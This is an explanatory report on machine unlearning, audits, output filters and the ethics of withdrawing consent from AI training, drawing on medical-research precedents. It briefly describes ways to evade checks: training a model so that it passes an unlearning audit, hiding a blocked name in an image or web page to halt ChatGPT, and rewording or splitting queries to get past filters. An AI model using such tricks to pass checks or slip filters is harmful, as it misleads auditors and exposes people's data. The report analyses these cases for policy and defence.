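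To fix a method that fails the audit, they train the unlearned model further until the removed answers have a gap of 6, which makes each token about 400 times less probable on average. The extra training makes the removal easier for outsiders to notice, so they also change how the product answers questions. The original model drafts an answer, and the software rejects the draft if its gap is too large and tries again without the draft's main words.

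With 20 authors removed from a model with 8 billion weights, the average audit score rose from 0.944 to 0.997. But on the MUSE news articles, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.57 to 0.38 because the software also rejected answers it should have kept.

Passing the audit is weak evidence for someone who has withdrawn consent, because the company can train a model to pass it, and a pass shows only that her text became less probable. The original model, trained on her chats, still drafts every answer. Both models' weights must also stay secret. Tiwary and colleagues warn that anyone who obtained either could use the gap to extract the deleted data.

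An honest company might fail this check if the user's chats barely affected the May model. A model retrained without those chats would assign them almost the same probabilities as the May model does, so the gap would be close to zero.

### Deletions that tests miss

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* that tests can miss even perfect removal. They trained 502 models for an experiment that guaranteed a known record's removal by retraining without it, then tested whether they could detect the removal. Many removals went undetected at the permitted rate of false alarms. For 7.8% of the records, the test worked only when it used more of the model's internal numbers than the final layer uses.

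They also proved a limit on how much a fixed set of measurements can reveal. Suppose an auditor takes d measurements of a model and wants a separate test for each of n possible deletions. Each test multiplies the measurements by its own weights and adds them up. The total must be at least a when the test's own record is missing and between −b and b when a different one is. If ρ = b/a, then:

d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

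With ρ = 0.1, tests for 256 records need at least 73 measurements. A second bound shows that the required number keeps growing with the logarithm of n. Both bounds apply only to tests of this additive kind, and having enough measurements doesn't guarantee that a test will work.

The auditor also has to measure the right thing. In an artificial task, models learned 256 combinations of colour and shape, and researchers removed one combination at a time by retraining. They detected all 256 removals by counting the combinations in a model's output, but couldn't reliably detect any by counting colours and shapes separately in the same output.

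A test can also report success when only some of the data is gone. If the company finds and removes only 150 of the user's 200 chats, a test that reacts to the removal of any one of those 150 could pass. Luo and colleagues prove that no additive test can always avoid this. If the measurements after full removal lie halfway between those after two partial removals, an additive test must give full removal the average of the two partial scores, so it can't score full removal high and both partial removals low.

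The paper's abstract also says that only retraining handled every deletion request in the artificial task. That is too strong, because five of 28 unlearning configurations also did after 800 training updates.

### How removal can expose people

Unusual refusals can reveal who asked for removal, and so can comparing two versions of a model. If the May model answered questions about the user and the July model writes nonsense about her, anyone who compares them can guess that she asked for removal. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work by Min Chen and colleagues in 2021 and by Bertran and colleagues in 2024 that used differences between the models before and after deletion to infer or reconstruct deleted records.

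A linear model shows why this is possible. Each record's pull on the weights is its list of features multiplied by one number. The update that removes the record depends on that pull, so someone who has the weights from before and after the update, and knows enough about how the error changes with the weights, can work back towards the features unless added noise hides them. The danger is greatest for models with public weights, because people can keep the old version and compare it with the new one.

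An outsider may be able to detect unlearning without the old model. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a 2026 paper by Yiwei Chen and colleagues, is about detecting traces of unlearning in a model's outputs. Tiwary and colleagues simulated an outsider who scored how abnormal a model's answers looked. For one unlearning method, these scores could separate answers about removed data from other answers 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After their remedy, the figure was between 61% and 65% for every method.

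A company could reduce this risk by removing many people's data in one update, so that a change is harder to connect to one request. It should also give detailed audit results only to the person concerned or a regulator, since a public list of successful removals would identify everyone on it.

### Checking the whole product

Xu and colleagues distinguish a claim about a model, which covers its weights and behaviour, from a claim about a system, which also covers the information stored around the model. They use the term "split forgetting" for cases where information is removed from one place but can still come out through another. For example, if the chatbot saved the user's message about her sister's illness, summarised it for her profile, and stored an answer based on that summary, deleting the message would leave the summary and the answer in place.

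One audit tested whether deleted data was gone from AI agents' memory. The researchers planted invented secrets in 50 conversation histories, deleted the secrets in several ways and then tried to extract them. The audit's scores measure how much they recovered word for word from the memory store that leaked most.

| What the researchers did | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the original entries | 0.20 | 0.22 |
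| Also rewrote the summaries | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Purged all the affected memory | 0 | 0 |

Another experiment tried to remove 100 medical questions from both a system's memory and its model. Searches of the memory then found none of them, but the model still answered 73% of them correctly. Some of those answers may have come from general medical knowledge, so this doesn't prove that the removal failed. But it does show that finding nothing in the memory is weak evidence that the data is gone from the model.

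Agents that act for their users create still more copies. If the user's agent emailed a clinic about her sister, clearing its memory won't recall the email. Deleted information can also return when an old copy of a database is reconnected, so the company has to repeat its tests after such changes.

Xu and colleagues recommend listing every route by which the information could come out, then reporting what share of those routes the company tested and what share passed. If a company lists ten routes, tests eight and finds that seven pass, it should report 80% tested and 70% passed. Reporting seven out of eight would hide the two untested routes. Both percentages still depend on the list, because a route that nobody thought of doesn't lower either one.

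## Can filtering a model's outputs take the place of removal?

Filtering can replace removal for someone who only wants a specific detail, such as her phone number, kept out of a chatbot's answers. Because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, it isn't enough for someone who no longer wants to contribute to the model. Filters cost almost nothing compared with retraining, but they often miss reworded information, and they protect people only in products that run them.

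### How filters work

The simplest filter is a blocklist. If the company in the running example wants to keep the user's phone number out of its chatbot's answers, it adds the number to a list, and software compares every answer with the list before the customer sees it. When the software finds a match, it deletes the number or replaces the whole answer with an error message. The match has to be exact, so the software must first convert all phone numbers to one format. Otherwise, the number would get through if it were written with a country code.

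Detection and masking works without a list of people. The software looks for anything that has the form of personal data and replaces it with a placeholder. A short program can recognise the patterns of email addresses and phone numbers. For names, companies use named entity recognition, in which a small language model marks the words that refer to people, places or organisations. CNIL recommends this method for products whose purpose isn't to give out personal data. A general chatbot can't mask every name, since people ask it about politicians and novelists, but it could mask most phone numbers.

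A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category. The company can run it on the customer's question, where it can stop a request before the main model processes it, or on the finished answer. Unlike a blocklist, a classifier can recognise a fact that has been reworded.

The company can also add an instruction to the hidden prompt placed before each conversation, telling the model not to discuss certain people. This works only to the extent that the model follows the instruction. Xu and colleagues describe a variant called in-context unlearning, which puts the withdrawn examples into the prompt with false labels, next to other examples with correct labels. In classification tests, this made the model less confident about the withdrawn examples. Using this method on the user's chats would mean giving her words to the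 model again with every request.

The setup times in this table are rough guesses and leave out testing.

| Filter | Extra work for each request | Time to set up | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | A text search, practically free | Minutes | The exact strings to block |
| Detection and masking | A pattern search and a pass through a small model | Days | Rules on what to mask |
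| Classifier | A pass through a second model | Days | Labelled examples |
| Instruction in the prompt | A few dozen tokens, more for each person listed | Minutes | A description of what to withhold |

Even a large classifier, with 7 billion weights, is cheap to run. It performs about 14 billion operations per token, or 7 trillion for a 500-token answer. At the chip speed and price used earlier for Olmo 3, checking a million answers would cost about $10. The company could check about 275 billion answers for the $2.75 million it would cost to retrain Olmo 3.

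### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT would not write the name David Mayer. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT began to answer "Who is David Mayer?", then stopped, erased the text on the screen and showed an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed three more names and attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter on ChatGPT's output. Developers could still get answers about all of these names from OpenAI's models through its programming interface.

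The filter probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. In 2023 Hood threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He gave the company 28 days, and within that time it agreed to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley. But complaints don't fully explain which names were blocked. Zittrain said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him, and when Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, who had sued the company for defamation, ChatGPT answered normally. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and it unblocked the name in early December.

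The problem for most of these people seems to have been false statements about them. Blocking their names stopped those statements, but it also stopped every true one. In The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024), Turley complained of being "effectively erased by the program after the error was raised".

Filtering by name is imprecise because many people can share a name. If one David Mayer asks for privacy, the block also covers every other David Mayer, and a teacher with a student of that name can't get help sorting a class list. The New York Times reported on a theatre professor named David Mayer, who lived in Manchester and died in 2023. A Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had once used his name as an alias, and for years the professor's travel plans fell through and his payments were frozen. OpenAI would not say whether this was related to ChatGPT's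 error. Either way, the watch list had the same flaw as the chatbot's filter, since it matched a name without checking whose it was. A filter could also check the person's city or employer, but the company would then have to store more information about someone who had asked it to keep less.

The block also gave strangers a way to interfere with other people's chats. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, hid a blocked name in faint lettering inside a picture of a maths equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could keep ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a blocked name to the text.

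OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to stop personal details from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. The person must supply the details, links to chats that contain them, reasons for removing them and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs factors such as the person's role in public life and how sensitive, accurate and old the information is. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it enforces its decisions with a filter or by changing the model.

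This process suits people whose details have already appeared in a model's outputs. If the user in the example has never seen ChatGPT output her phone number, she has no chat to link to.

### How filters compare with unlearning

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether simple filters could match unlearning on unlearning benchmarks. The first test used an instruction telling models to answer as if they had never known about Harry Potter. The instruction halved the score of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on a scale of familiarity with the books, though 20 steps of unlearning lowered it further. Larger models followed the instruction more closely, and GPT-4 with the instruction scored lower than any of the unlearned models.

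The one-sentence instruction about Harry Potter unexpectedly worsened the 7-billion-weight model's answers to unrelated questions. Its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, which is worse than guessing among the four options. An unlearned version scored 55.7%.

On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, the instruction had no effect, but output filters worked well. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of questions about removed authors that the filter blocked. The second is the share of other questions that the model still answered correctly.

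| Filter | 2 authors removed | 20 authors removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked whether the answer concerns a listed author | 95% / 99.8% | 92.2% / 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, asked the same | 82.5% / 75.3% | 92.5% / 21.2% |
| Llama 2 7B with a trained classifier layer | 97% / 99% | 97% / 93% |
| Search for the authors' names | 100% / 100% | 92% / 100% |

The untrained Llama filter blocked most of the harmless answers once the list had 20 names. Training one extra layer, which the researchers could do on a single graphics card, largely fixed this. But a plain search for names did about as well as any other method. Thaker and colleagues see this as a weakness of the TOFU benchmark, because nearly every question names exactly one author. The search also never blocked one author's answers because of another's name, so TOFU has no equivalent of the David Mayer problem.

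TOFU understates how serious false alarms would be in a busy chatbot, because the removed authors make up 1% to 10% of its data. If only ten in every million chatbot answers concern someone on the company's list, a classifier that catches 97% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would stop nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 harmless answers. The company could avoid most of these false alarms by running the classifier only on answers that contain a listed name or number.

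The third benchmark was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Filtering the output is useless when the output is a single letter, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. A Llama model checked whether each question was about biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If it wouldn't, the main model was told to give a random wrong answer.

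| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous chemistry | Ordinary virology | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.7% | 45.8% | 52.4% | 7.33 |
| RMU | 31.2% | 45.8% | 25.9% | 7.10 |
| Question filter | 47.5% | 35.3% | 48.2% | 6.48 |

The filter held back less of the hazardous biology than RMU did, but it left ordinary virology almost intact, while RMU halved the score.

These results support the claim that filters are comparable to unlearning on benchmarks, though this mostly reflects what the benchmarks measure. Thaker and colleagues assumed that users ask ordinary questions and don't try to break the filter. They also acknowledged that their TOFU filters would fail a statistical comparison with a retrained model. One clear practical advantage of filters is that they can return a fixed refusal, whereas the unlearned models were more likely to make something up.

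A later WMDP comparison was less favourable to simple filters. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), which compares research ideas from language models with ideas from people, includes a project that tested several guardrails. Prompting and simple filtering both cut the conversation score from 7.99 to less than 2, which made the chatbot nearly useless for conversation. The project's own system, which divided the work among four GPT-4 sessions with separate instructions, lowered the hazardous biology score from 70.9% to 26.3% and kept the conversation score at 7.57. However, running several large models for one answer takes far more computation than a text search. A single project is weak evidence, and the gap between its results and Thaker's suggests that a filter's details matter a great deal.

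### How removed knowledge comes back

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect removal can leave a need for filters, because of in-context learning, a model's ability to use information in its prompt that it never trained on. They imagine a model that has learned the concepts "cat", "zebra", "big" and "striped". Its developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. A user then writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could prevent this by removing "striped" too, but the model needs that concept for zebras.

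In their notation, M is the original model, M̂ is the model after removal, and x is a question about the removed subject:

M(x) ≈ M̂(prompt + x)

With the right prompt, the model after removal answers roughly as the original did. This would be true even of a model retrained from scratch, so a company that must keep its chatbot off a subject has to filter as well. Shumailov and colleagues think filters can fail too, because someone can split a forbidden question into parts that each look harmless. They support their case with reasoning and invented examples, not measurements.

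They limit the argument to dangerous or otherwise forbidden knowledge and exclude privacy. Much of it doesn't apply to the user's case, because a model can't work out her phone number from simpler facts, and a stranger who types the number into the prompt already has it.

But a chatbot may also add search results to the customer's prompt, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can show personal information it finds on the web. If an old web page lists the user's number, the chatbot could give it to a stranger even after the company had retrained the model without her chats. An output filter would prevent this exposure where removal can't, because the filter checks the finished answer wherever the information came from.

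### What gets past a filter

A filter that looks for the sister's name next to the word "epilepsy" will miss an answer that mentions her seizures, or one in French. Someone who suspects a filter can ask for a phone number spelled out in words or written backwards. Classifiers handle rewording better, but attackers can write text designed to be misclassified.

The company also has to decide what the filter should cover. Yoon and colleagues ask whether forgetting Stephen King would mean forgetting his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the films. A private person's request can be just as unclear. The user may want the chatbot not to reveal her sister's illness but still to help a colleague write her a birthday message.

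Anyone can run published weights, such as those of Apertus, without the filter. A filter can also be missing when the weights are secret, as it was from the programming interface in 2024. CNIL says a provider should give the businesses that deploy its model the means to apply such measures themselves.

A blocklist is also a sensitive record. It contains the details of people who particularly wanted privacy, and the company has to keep it for as long as it uses the model. CNIL tells companies to secure it. A company could store entries such as phone numbers as hashes, codes that are easy to calculate from the original but hard to turn back into it. It would have to mix a secret key into the calculation, because there are only about 200 million possible French mobile numbers and a computer could otherwise quickly hash them all to find a match.

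Even if a list of blocked names is stored securely, the chatbot's behaviour can reveal who is on it. Users on Reddit and other social media found ChatGPT's blocked names by trying one name after another.

Some filters require people to hand over more data than they wanted to protect. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) describes a YouTube system that scans new uploads for AI-altered videos of a particular person and can now block them. The system needs the person's face on file to recognise them.

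### What the person wants

Whether a filter is enough depends on why someone withdrew. If the user fears the chatbot will give strangers her phone number, a blocklist works well. The number is nearly unique, so blocking it avoids the problem of people who share a name, and the company could start the same day. Her sister's illness is harder to protect because people can describe it in so many ways. A filter still lowers the risk, and it can cover the months before the next retraining, a use that French guidance allows. The company must also apply the filter to any new product it launches on the same model.

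A filter does nothing for someone who regrets having contributed to a model's training. Suppose a translator let a company train on her work, then withdrew because its chatbot was taking her customers. She objects that her sentences made the chatbot a better translator, not that it might repeat them, and it would translate just as well if a filter blocked them all. Unlearning methods that only suppress her sentences inside the weights would not satisfy her either.

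### Permission for each new video

Some video generators check for consent each time someone makes a video, so a withdrawal takes effect from the next one. OpenAI's Sora app let people record their face and voice as a "character" that other users could put in videos. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), the owner decided who could use the character and could revoke that access at any time. Owners could also see and delete any video with their character in it, including other users' unpublished drafts.

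Revocation was possible because each character was a separate record with its own permissions. The May model contains no such record for the user's 200 chats, but the company could give her similar control over the chatbot's memory of past conversations.

OpenAI published its description of these controls on 23 March 2026. A day later, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company was shutting Sora down to free computing power for other work. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the API to close on 24 September. OpenAI promises in *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* to permanently delete users' data after any final export period.

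YouTube offers a narrower version, an avatar that only its owner can use. Deleting the avatar permanently removes the recorded selfie and voice data and prevents new videos, but it doesn't automatically remove videos the owner has already published or other people's remixes of them. The owner has to delete the videos separately, and can remove the remixes by opting the original video out of remixing.

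Meta took the opposite approach in July 2026 with Muse Image, a feature that let people generate pictures of any adult with a public Instagram account unless that person had opted out. It didn't notify the people in the pictures. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported objections from privacy advocates, the talent agency CAA and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Meta dropped the feature within days, Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported for Reuters in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. Dropping it stopped people from making new pictures with the feature, but removed nothing from models that Meta had already trained on public posts.

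## What is owed to a person who changes their mind?

Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong a person. Surgery, for example, would be assault without the patient's agreement. In March, the chatbot user consented to training, so the company wronged nobody when it built the May model. She withdrew that permission in her June message, and from then on the company needed some other justification for anything that depended on it.

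Training another model on the 200 chats clearly depended on her consent. Answering customers with the May model is a harder case. On one view, every answer is a new use of her chats, because they helped to set the weights. On another, she permitted the company to make the model, and it may keep what it made, just as a teacher may keep teaching what they learned from a student's essay after the student asks for the essay back.

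The comparison with the teacher seems right for most of what a chatbot does. When the model explains a tax form to a stranger, the company isn't doing anything to the user that needs her permission. But if the model gives out her phone number, the company does something new to her, just as a teacher does something new to a student by reading the student's essay aloud in class. Whether a use of the model is a new act against her depends on how it affects her.

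What she is owed also depends on what she agreed to. If the screen in March explained that finished models would stay in service, she agreed to the May model's continued use. If it said only that she could change her mind at any time, she could reasonably have expected more.

### How medical research handles withdrawal

Medical researchers have argued about withdrawal since the 1940s, and most of their current rules apply only to what happens after a person withdraws. *The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014) starts with the Nuremberg Code, which followed the trials of Nazi doctors. The code let people end an experiment only if they reached a state in which continuing seemed impossible to them. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki later allowed withdrawal at any time and without reprisal. In 2003 a UNESCO declaration went further and called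 for samples and genetic data to be handled as the person wished.

International guidelines for epidemiology then narrowed the right to withdraw in 2009. Researchers had to stop collecting new data about someone who withdrew, but they could keep what they already had if they had said at the outset that they would. The change suited biobanks, which store samples and health records for use in many studies. A patient can leave a drug trial, but nobody can remove a person's data from an average that a biobank study has already calculated. Melham and colleagues conclude that withdrawing from a biobank can only mean forbidding future use.

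UK Biobank, which has followed its volunteers' health for many years, offers them three ways to leave.

| Choice | Contact with the participant | New information from health records | Samples and data already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Stops | Continues | Stay in use |
| No further access | Stops | Stops | Stay in use |
| No further use | Stops | Stops | UK Biobank destroys them |

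Even "no further use" has limits. According to Melham and colleagues, UK Biobank told participants that it might not be able to trace every remnant of a sample it had sent out and could not remove information from analyses already done. HUNT, a Norwegian biobank, lets ongoing projects keep the de-identified data of people who withdraw.

UK Biobank has also had trouble making researchers comply. *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* explains that from October 2025 researchers on UK Biobank's online platform could choose whether to process withdrawals, and that the platform began enforcing them only on 1 April 2026. Researchers now lose access to files containing a withdrawn participant's data until they process the withdrawal. That month, reports emerged that de-identified UK Biobank data had appeared on commercial websites overseas. In its plans for better security, UK Biobank says it needs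 to remove downloaded datasets from researchers "as far as possible".

Drug trials have a much stricter rule. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets patients leave a trial, but its guidance (FDA, 2008) requires the study to keep all data collected before they withdrew. The agency had already told a critic in 1996 that "the fact of having been in an investigation cannot be taken back".

The FDA is mainly worried about bias, because the people who leave are often those who did badly on the drug. Suppose 20 of 100 patients become ill from a drug, and ten of those 20 withdraw their data. The apparent rate of illness falls from 20% to 11%, and later patients take a drug that looks safer than it is. A dishonest company could encourage unhappy patients to leave.

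Outside FDA trials, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the US health department, lets US researchers either keep data they have already collected or honour a request to destroy it. OHRP's *Guidance on Withdrawal of Subjects* (2010) describes a middle position in US health privacy law. If someone revokes permission in writing, researchers who have already relied on it may continue to use the data, but only as far as needed to protect the integrity of the study.

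### Is a trained model like a finished study?

A model, like a finished study, combines many people's contributions into something others build on, but the FDA's reasons for keeping trial data apply poorly to chatbots. Removing the unhappy patients from a trial makes its estimate of a drug's effects wrong, while removing 200 ordinary chats from a training set doesn't make the model wrong about anything.

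There are exceptions. If speakers of one dialect withdrew in large numbers, later models might serve other speakers of that dialect worse. A company's records of harmful answers also resemble a clinical trial's safety data. If a chatbot gave someone dangerous medical advice, there is a good case for keeping the evidence even after that person withdraws.

Researchers also stop using a study's data once they have published the result, whereas a model stays in service and people can copy it or train it further. Stem cell lines are a closer comparison. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) points out that scientists can expand these lines indefinitely, send them around the world and turn them into other products. A donor may withdraw years after this has happened.

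Finally, a trained model can reveal information about individual participants, which a published average rarely does. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* requires researchers to consider whether a trained model could reproduce data about individual participants before they share it. If it could, UK Biobank treats sharing the model as giving direct access to the data, and forbids it. UK LLC, which links data from several British health studies, doesn't let any AI model leave its secure computing environment, in case the weights contain participants' data.

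UK Biobank's policy has no rule for what happens to a model when a participant whose data it was trained on later withdraws. It does require researchers to return the numbers their models learned, so that other researchers can use them. If a model is treated as participants' data when a researcher wants to share it, it would be odd to treat it as a finished analysis when a participant wants to leave.

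### Why let people withdraw at all?

Adults can bind themselves in many other parts of life, so the right to withdraw needs a defence. In *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010) reject the popular idea that consent must continue throughout an activity, as it must during sex. They imagine a furniture maker who agrees to deliver 500 beds to a hotel by 1 June or pay a penalty. If every agreement needed continual consent, the penalty would be illegitimate and nobody could make a binding contract.

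One argument that institutions should let participants withdraw from research without penalty rests on five reasons. First, researchers know more than participants about the risks. Second, participants can't foresee how burdensome a study will feel. Third, they can't insure themselves against a bad experience, whereas researchers can recruit extra people in case some leave. Fourth, research may invade the body. Fifth, the right to leave helps the public trust research.

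Schaefer and Wertheimer doubt that these reasons extend to taking back data, which they see as a question of control rather than protection from harm. They allow that privacy, discrimination or a property right might justify a right to take it back on other grounds. But apart from bodily invasion, their reasons fit the chatbot user rather well. The company knows far more than she does about what its model retains, and even the company can't predict in March which details people will be able to extract by June. She can't insure herself against that risk, while the company has millions of other users.

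For these reasons, she should be free to leave without a penalty, but it doesn't follow that the company must rebuild its model. Similarly, a patient who leaves a trial can't demand that the researchers repeat it.

People can also disagree about what counts as a penalty. Schaefer and Wertheimer distinguish taking away something a person is entitled to from withholding an extra benefit. Gemini users who opt out of training lose their chat history. Google might call that history an extra benefit, but keeping it doesn't require training on it, so losing it looks more like a penalty for refusing.

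Philosophers also disagree about whether a person should be able to give up the right to withdraw. Chwang (2008) argues that participants may sometimes waive it or agree to pay if they use it. Letting them do so respects their choices and could allow some studies that would otherwise never start. Melham and colleagues quote the ethicist Søren Holm for the opposite view, that the right is "unconditional and requires no explanation or justification".

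Schaefer and Wertheimer leave the question open, but their comparison with the minimum wage is a good argument against waivers. If workers could agree to less, employers would require them to, and the minimum would protect nobody. Chatbot companies could similarly add a waiver to the terms that every new user accepts. In *The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples*, Helgesson and Johnsson (2005) support a right to withdraw but would let participants waive it in certain cases. A publisher whose lawyers negotiate a licence seems a better candidate for a waiver than someone clicking through a sign-up screen.

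### March's preference or June's?

The company might reply that the user thought carefully in March and is just in a bad mood in June. Philosophers have several accounts of how to weigh a person's earlier wishes against later ones.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) imagines someone who, when young, wanted to be a poet no matter what he might want later, but who now has no interest in poetry. If a desire counts equally whenever a person has it, he still has a reason to write poems, which few people would accept. Parfit uses the example to argue against the theory that a rational person should be neutral between all the times of their life. The best objection to ignoring past desires is that people honour the wishes of the dead, all of which are past. But the poet is the better comparison for the user, because both have changed their minds and the dead have not.

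Parfit also describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. His earlier self has a real claim, because he foresaw his change of mind and obtained a promise to guard against it. The user made no such arrangement, and if anything, the company promised that she could change her mind.

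In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person making a decision should add up how good each option is for their past, present and future selves, giving each self a weight. Pettigrew argues that past selves can deserve some weight because of the sacrifices they made. Suppose that, on a common scale, the March self values staying in the model at 4 and leaving at 0, while the June self values leaving at 6 and staying at 0. If w is the weight of the March self and 1 − w that of the June self, staying is better only if:

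4w > 6(1 − w), or w > 0.6

Choosing the weights is difficult, and so is finding a scale that both selves share. Pettigrew's theory is for someone making a decision about their own life. If a company did this calculation for the user, it could reach whatever answer it liked by adjusting the weights.

Deferring to whatever the person wants later doesn't always work either. Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) considers someone who will wish they were single if they marry, and wish they were married if they don't. A user could be in a similar position if she withdrew and then missed a chatbot that understood her way of writing. But such cases may be a poor guide, because in them the choice creates the later preference, and most people who withdraw from training have some other reason, such as a data leak or a new worry about a relative.

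L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) questions the earlier decision itself. Some experiences, such as having a child, teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way and change what they care about. Paul argues that nobody can rationally decide whether to have such an experience by imagining what each outcome would be like for them. Critics reply that people can learn much from others who have already had the experience. Agreeing to AI training is hardly transformative, but losing one's faith may be, and a user who wrote openly about her faith and later left it might no longer recognise herself in the person who gave permission.

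The sharpest dispute is about dementia. Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems to enjoy her days. Suppose that, while she was well, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Dworkin argues that doctors should follow it, because her earlier decision expressed her convictions about her whole life and she can no longer make decisions of that kind. Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that few people plan their lives so coherently, that people sign such documents knowing little about what dementia will be like, and that the patient as she is now has interests of her own. The best objection to Dresser is that if doctors can ignore such a document whenever a patient seems content, signing one gives people very little control over their future.

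Even on Dworkin's view, the company could not hold the user to her March decision. Dworkin gives authority to an earlier choice when the person has lost the capacity to make a new one, and the user in June is as capable as she was in March. The permission is hers, so she can withdraw it without showing that her new preference is wiser than the old one. If she developed dementia and then asked to withdraw, Dworkin and Dresser might disagree about what to do, but leaving a training set risks so little that the company might as well grant her request.

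### Reliance, cost and small shares

By June, businesses may have built products on the May model, and withdrawing it would hurt customers who have never heard of the user. That is a good reason to keep the model running, but not to train a new one on her chats, since nobody has relied on a model that doesn't exist yet. The company's own reliance counts for less than its customers', because it knew in March that she could change her mind.

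Cost is a strong reason not to retrain a frontier model for one person's 200 chats. But that cost depends partly on choices the company made before training. If the company could have kept consented chats in a removable adapter at little extra cost, expense is a weak excuse for not removing them now.

The company might also say that one person's share is too small to matter, but it could say that to everyone who asks, and their decisions add up. In *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that about 60,000 more patients in England opted out of sharing their data in four months. The minister blamed mistrust of Palantir, a US data company. Losing one patient's data makes no noticeable difference to medical research, but losing data from tens of thousands might, especially if those patients have something in common.

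Parfit also gives an example of this, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. The combined result is agony, and Parfit concludes that each torturer acts wrongly because of what they do together. Keeping someone's chats in a model is nothing like torture, but withdrawals add up in the same way, so the company should count them as they arrive and say in advance what total would lead it to retrain.

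That total would still understate how many people object. In the interviews revisited in *If you give them your little finger, they’ll tear off your entire arm* (2020), people who had left a biobank and people who had stayed expressed the same worries about new uses of their samples, but drew opposite conclusions from those worries.

### Who owes it to her?

The developer owes the user the most, because it asked for her permission and controls both the training data and the weights. A deployer, meaning a business that runs the model in its own product, made her no promise, but it decides what its customers see and may keep its own memories and search indexes. If its chatbot reveals her phone number, the deployer is exposing her, regardless of who trained the model.

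In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026) use the UK Biobank leak to argue that institutions should remain accountable for data after they approve someone's access to it. For AI, this would mean that a developer has to tell its deployers about withdrawals and check that they act on them. Stanford Law School warns that removing a record from one model may leave patterns learned from that record in other products in the supply chain. Once a developer has published a model's weights, deployers may be the only ones who can still protect the person who withdrew.

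In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected should negotiate, rather than anyone's preferences. A standard for AI assistants could include keeping confidences, as good human assistants do, so the model itself could owe her that. But if it gives out the phone number anyway, it can't compensate her or retrain itself, and the companies that built and deployed it have to answer for the failure.

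### A graded answer

A reasonable answer would give the user some things unconditionally and make others depend on what the company can do.

| What she is owed | Mainly by | What could excuse the company |
|---|---|---|
| A clear statement, before she agrees, of what withdrawal can't undo | The developer | Nothing |
| No new training on her chats | The developer and anyone it gave them to | Being unable to find them, if it warned her of this |
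| Protection from exposure | The developer and the deployer | Having taken every reasonable precaution |
| Removal from existing models | The developer | Cost out of proportion to what removal would achieve |

Disclosing the limits on withdrawal before consent takes little effort, and OHRP already recommends that researchers do it. *The ethical aspects of exposome research*, a review of studies of people's lifelong environmental exposures, also reports the argument that scientists should be honest about how much they can destroy. But a company could use disclosure to take away the right to withdraw, by stating that it never removes anything and later claiming that the user had accepted this. Disclosure should therefore be able to limit removal from a finished model, but not the user's right to stop new training or her protection from exposure.

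The rule against new training is hard to apply to training runs that have already started. Biobanks such as HUNT let current projects finish. But a training run lasts for weeks, and every batch that includes her chats after she withdraws is a new use of them. If the company can still find the chats, it can at least skip the ones the run hasn't reached.

It could also offer her more than one way to withdraw. Melham and colleagues want biobanks to let people withdraw from particular kinds of research and rejoin later. A chatbot user might be happy to help with safety research but not with a commercial product, and a single on/off setting can't record that.

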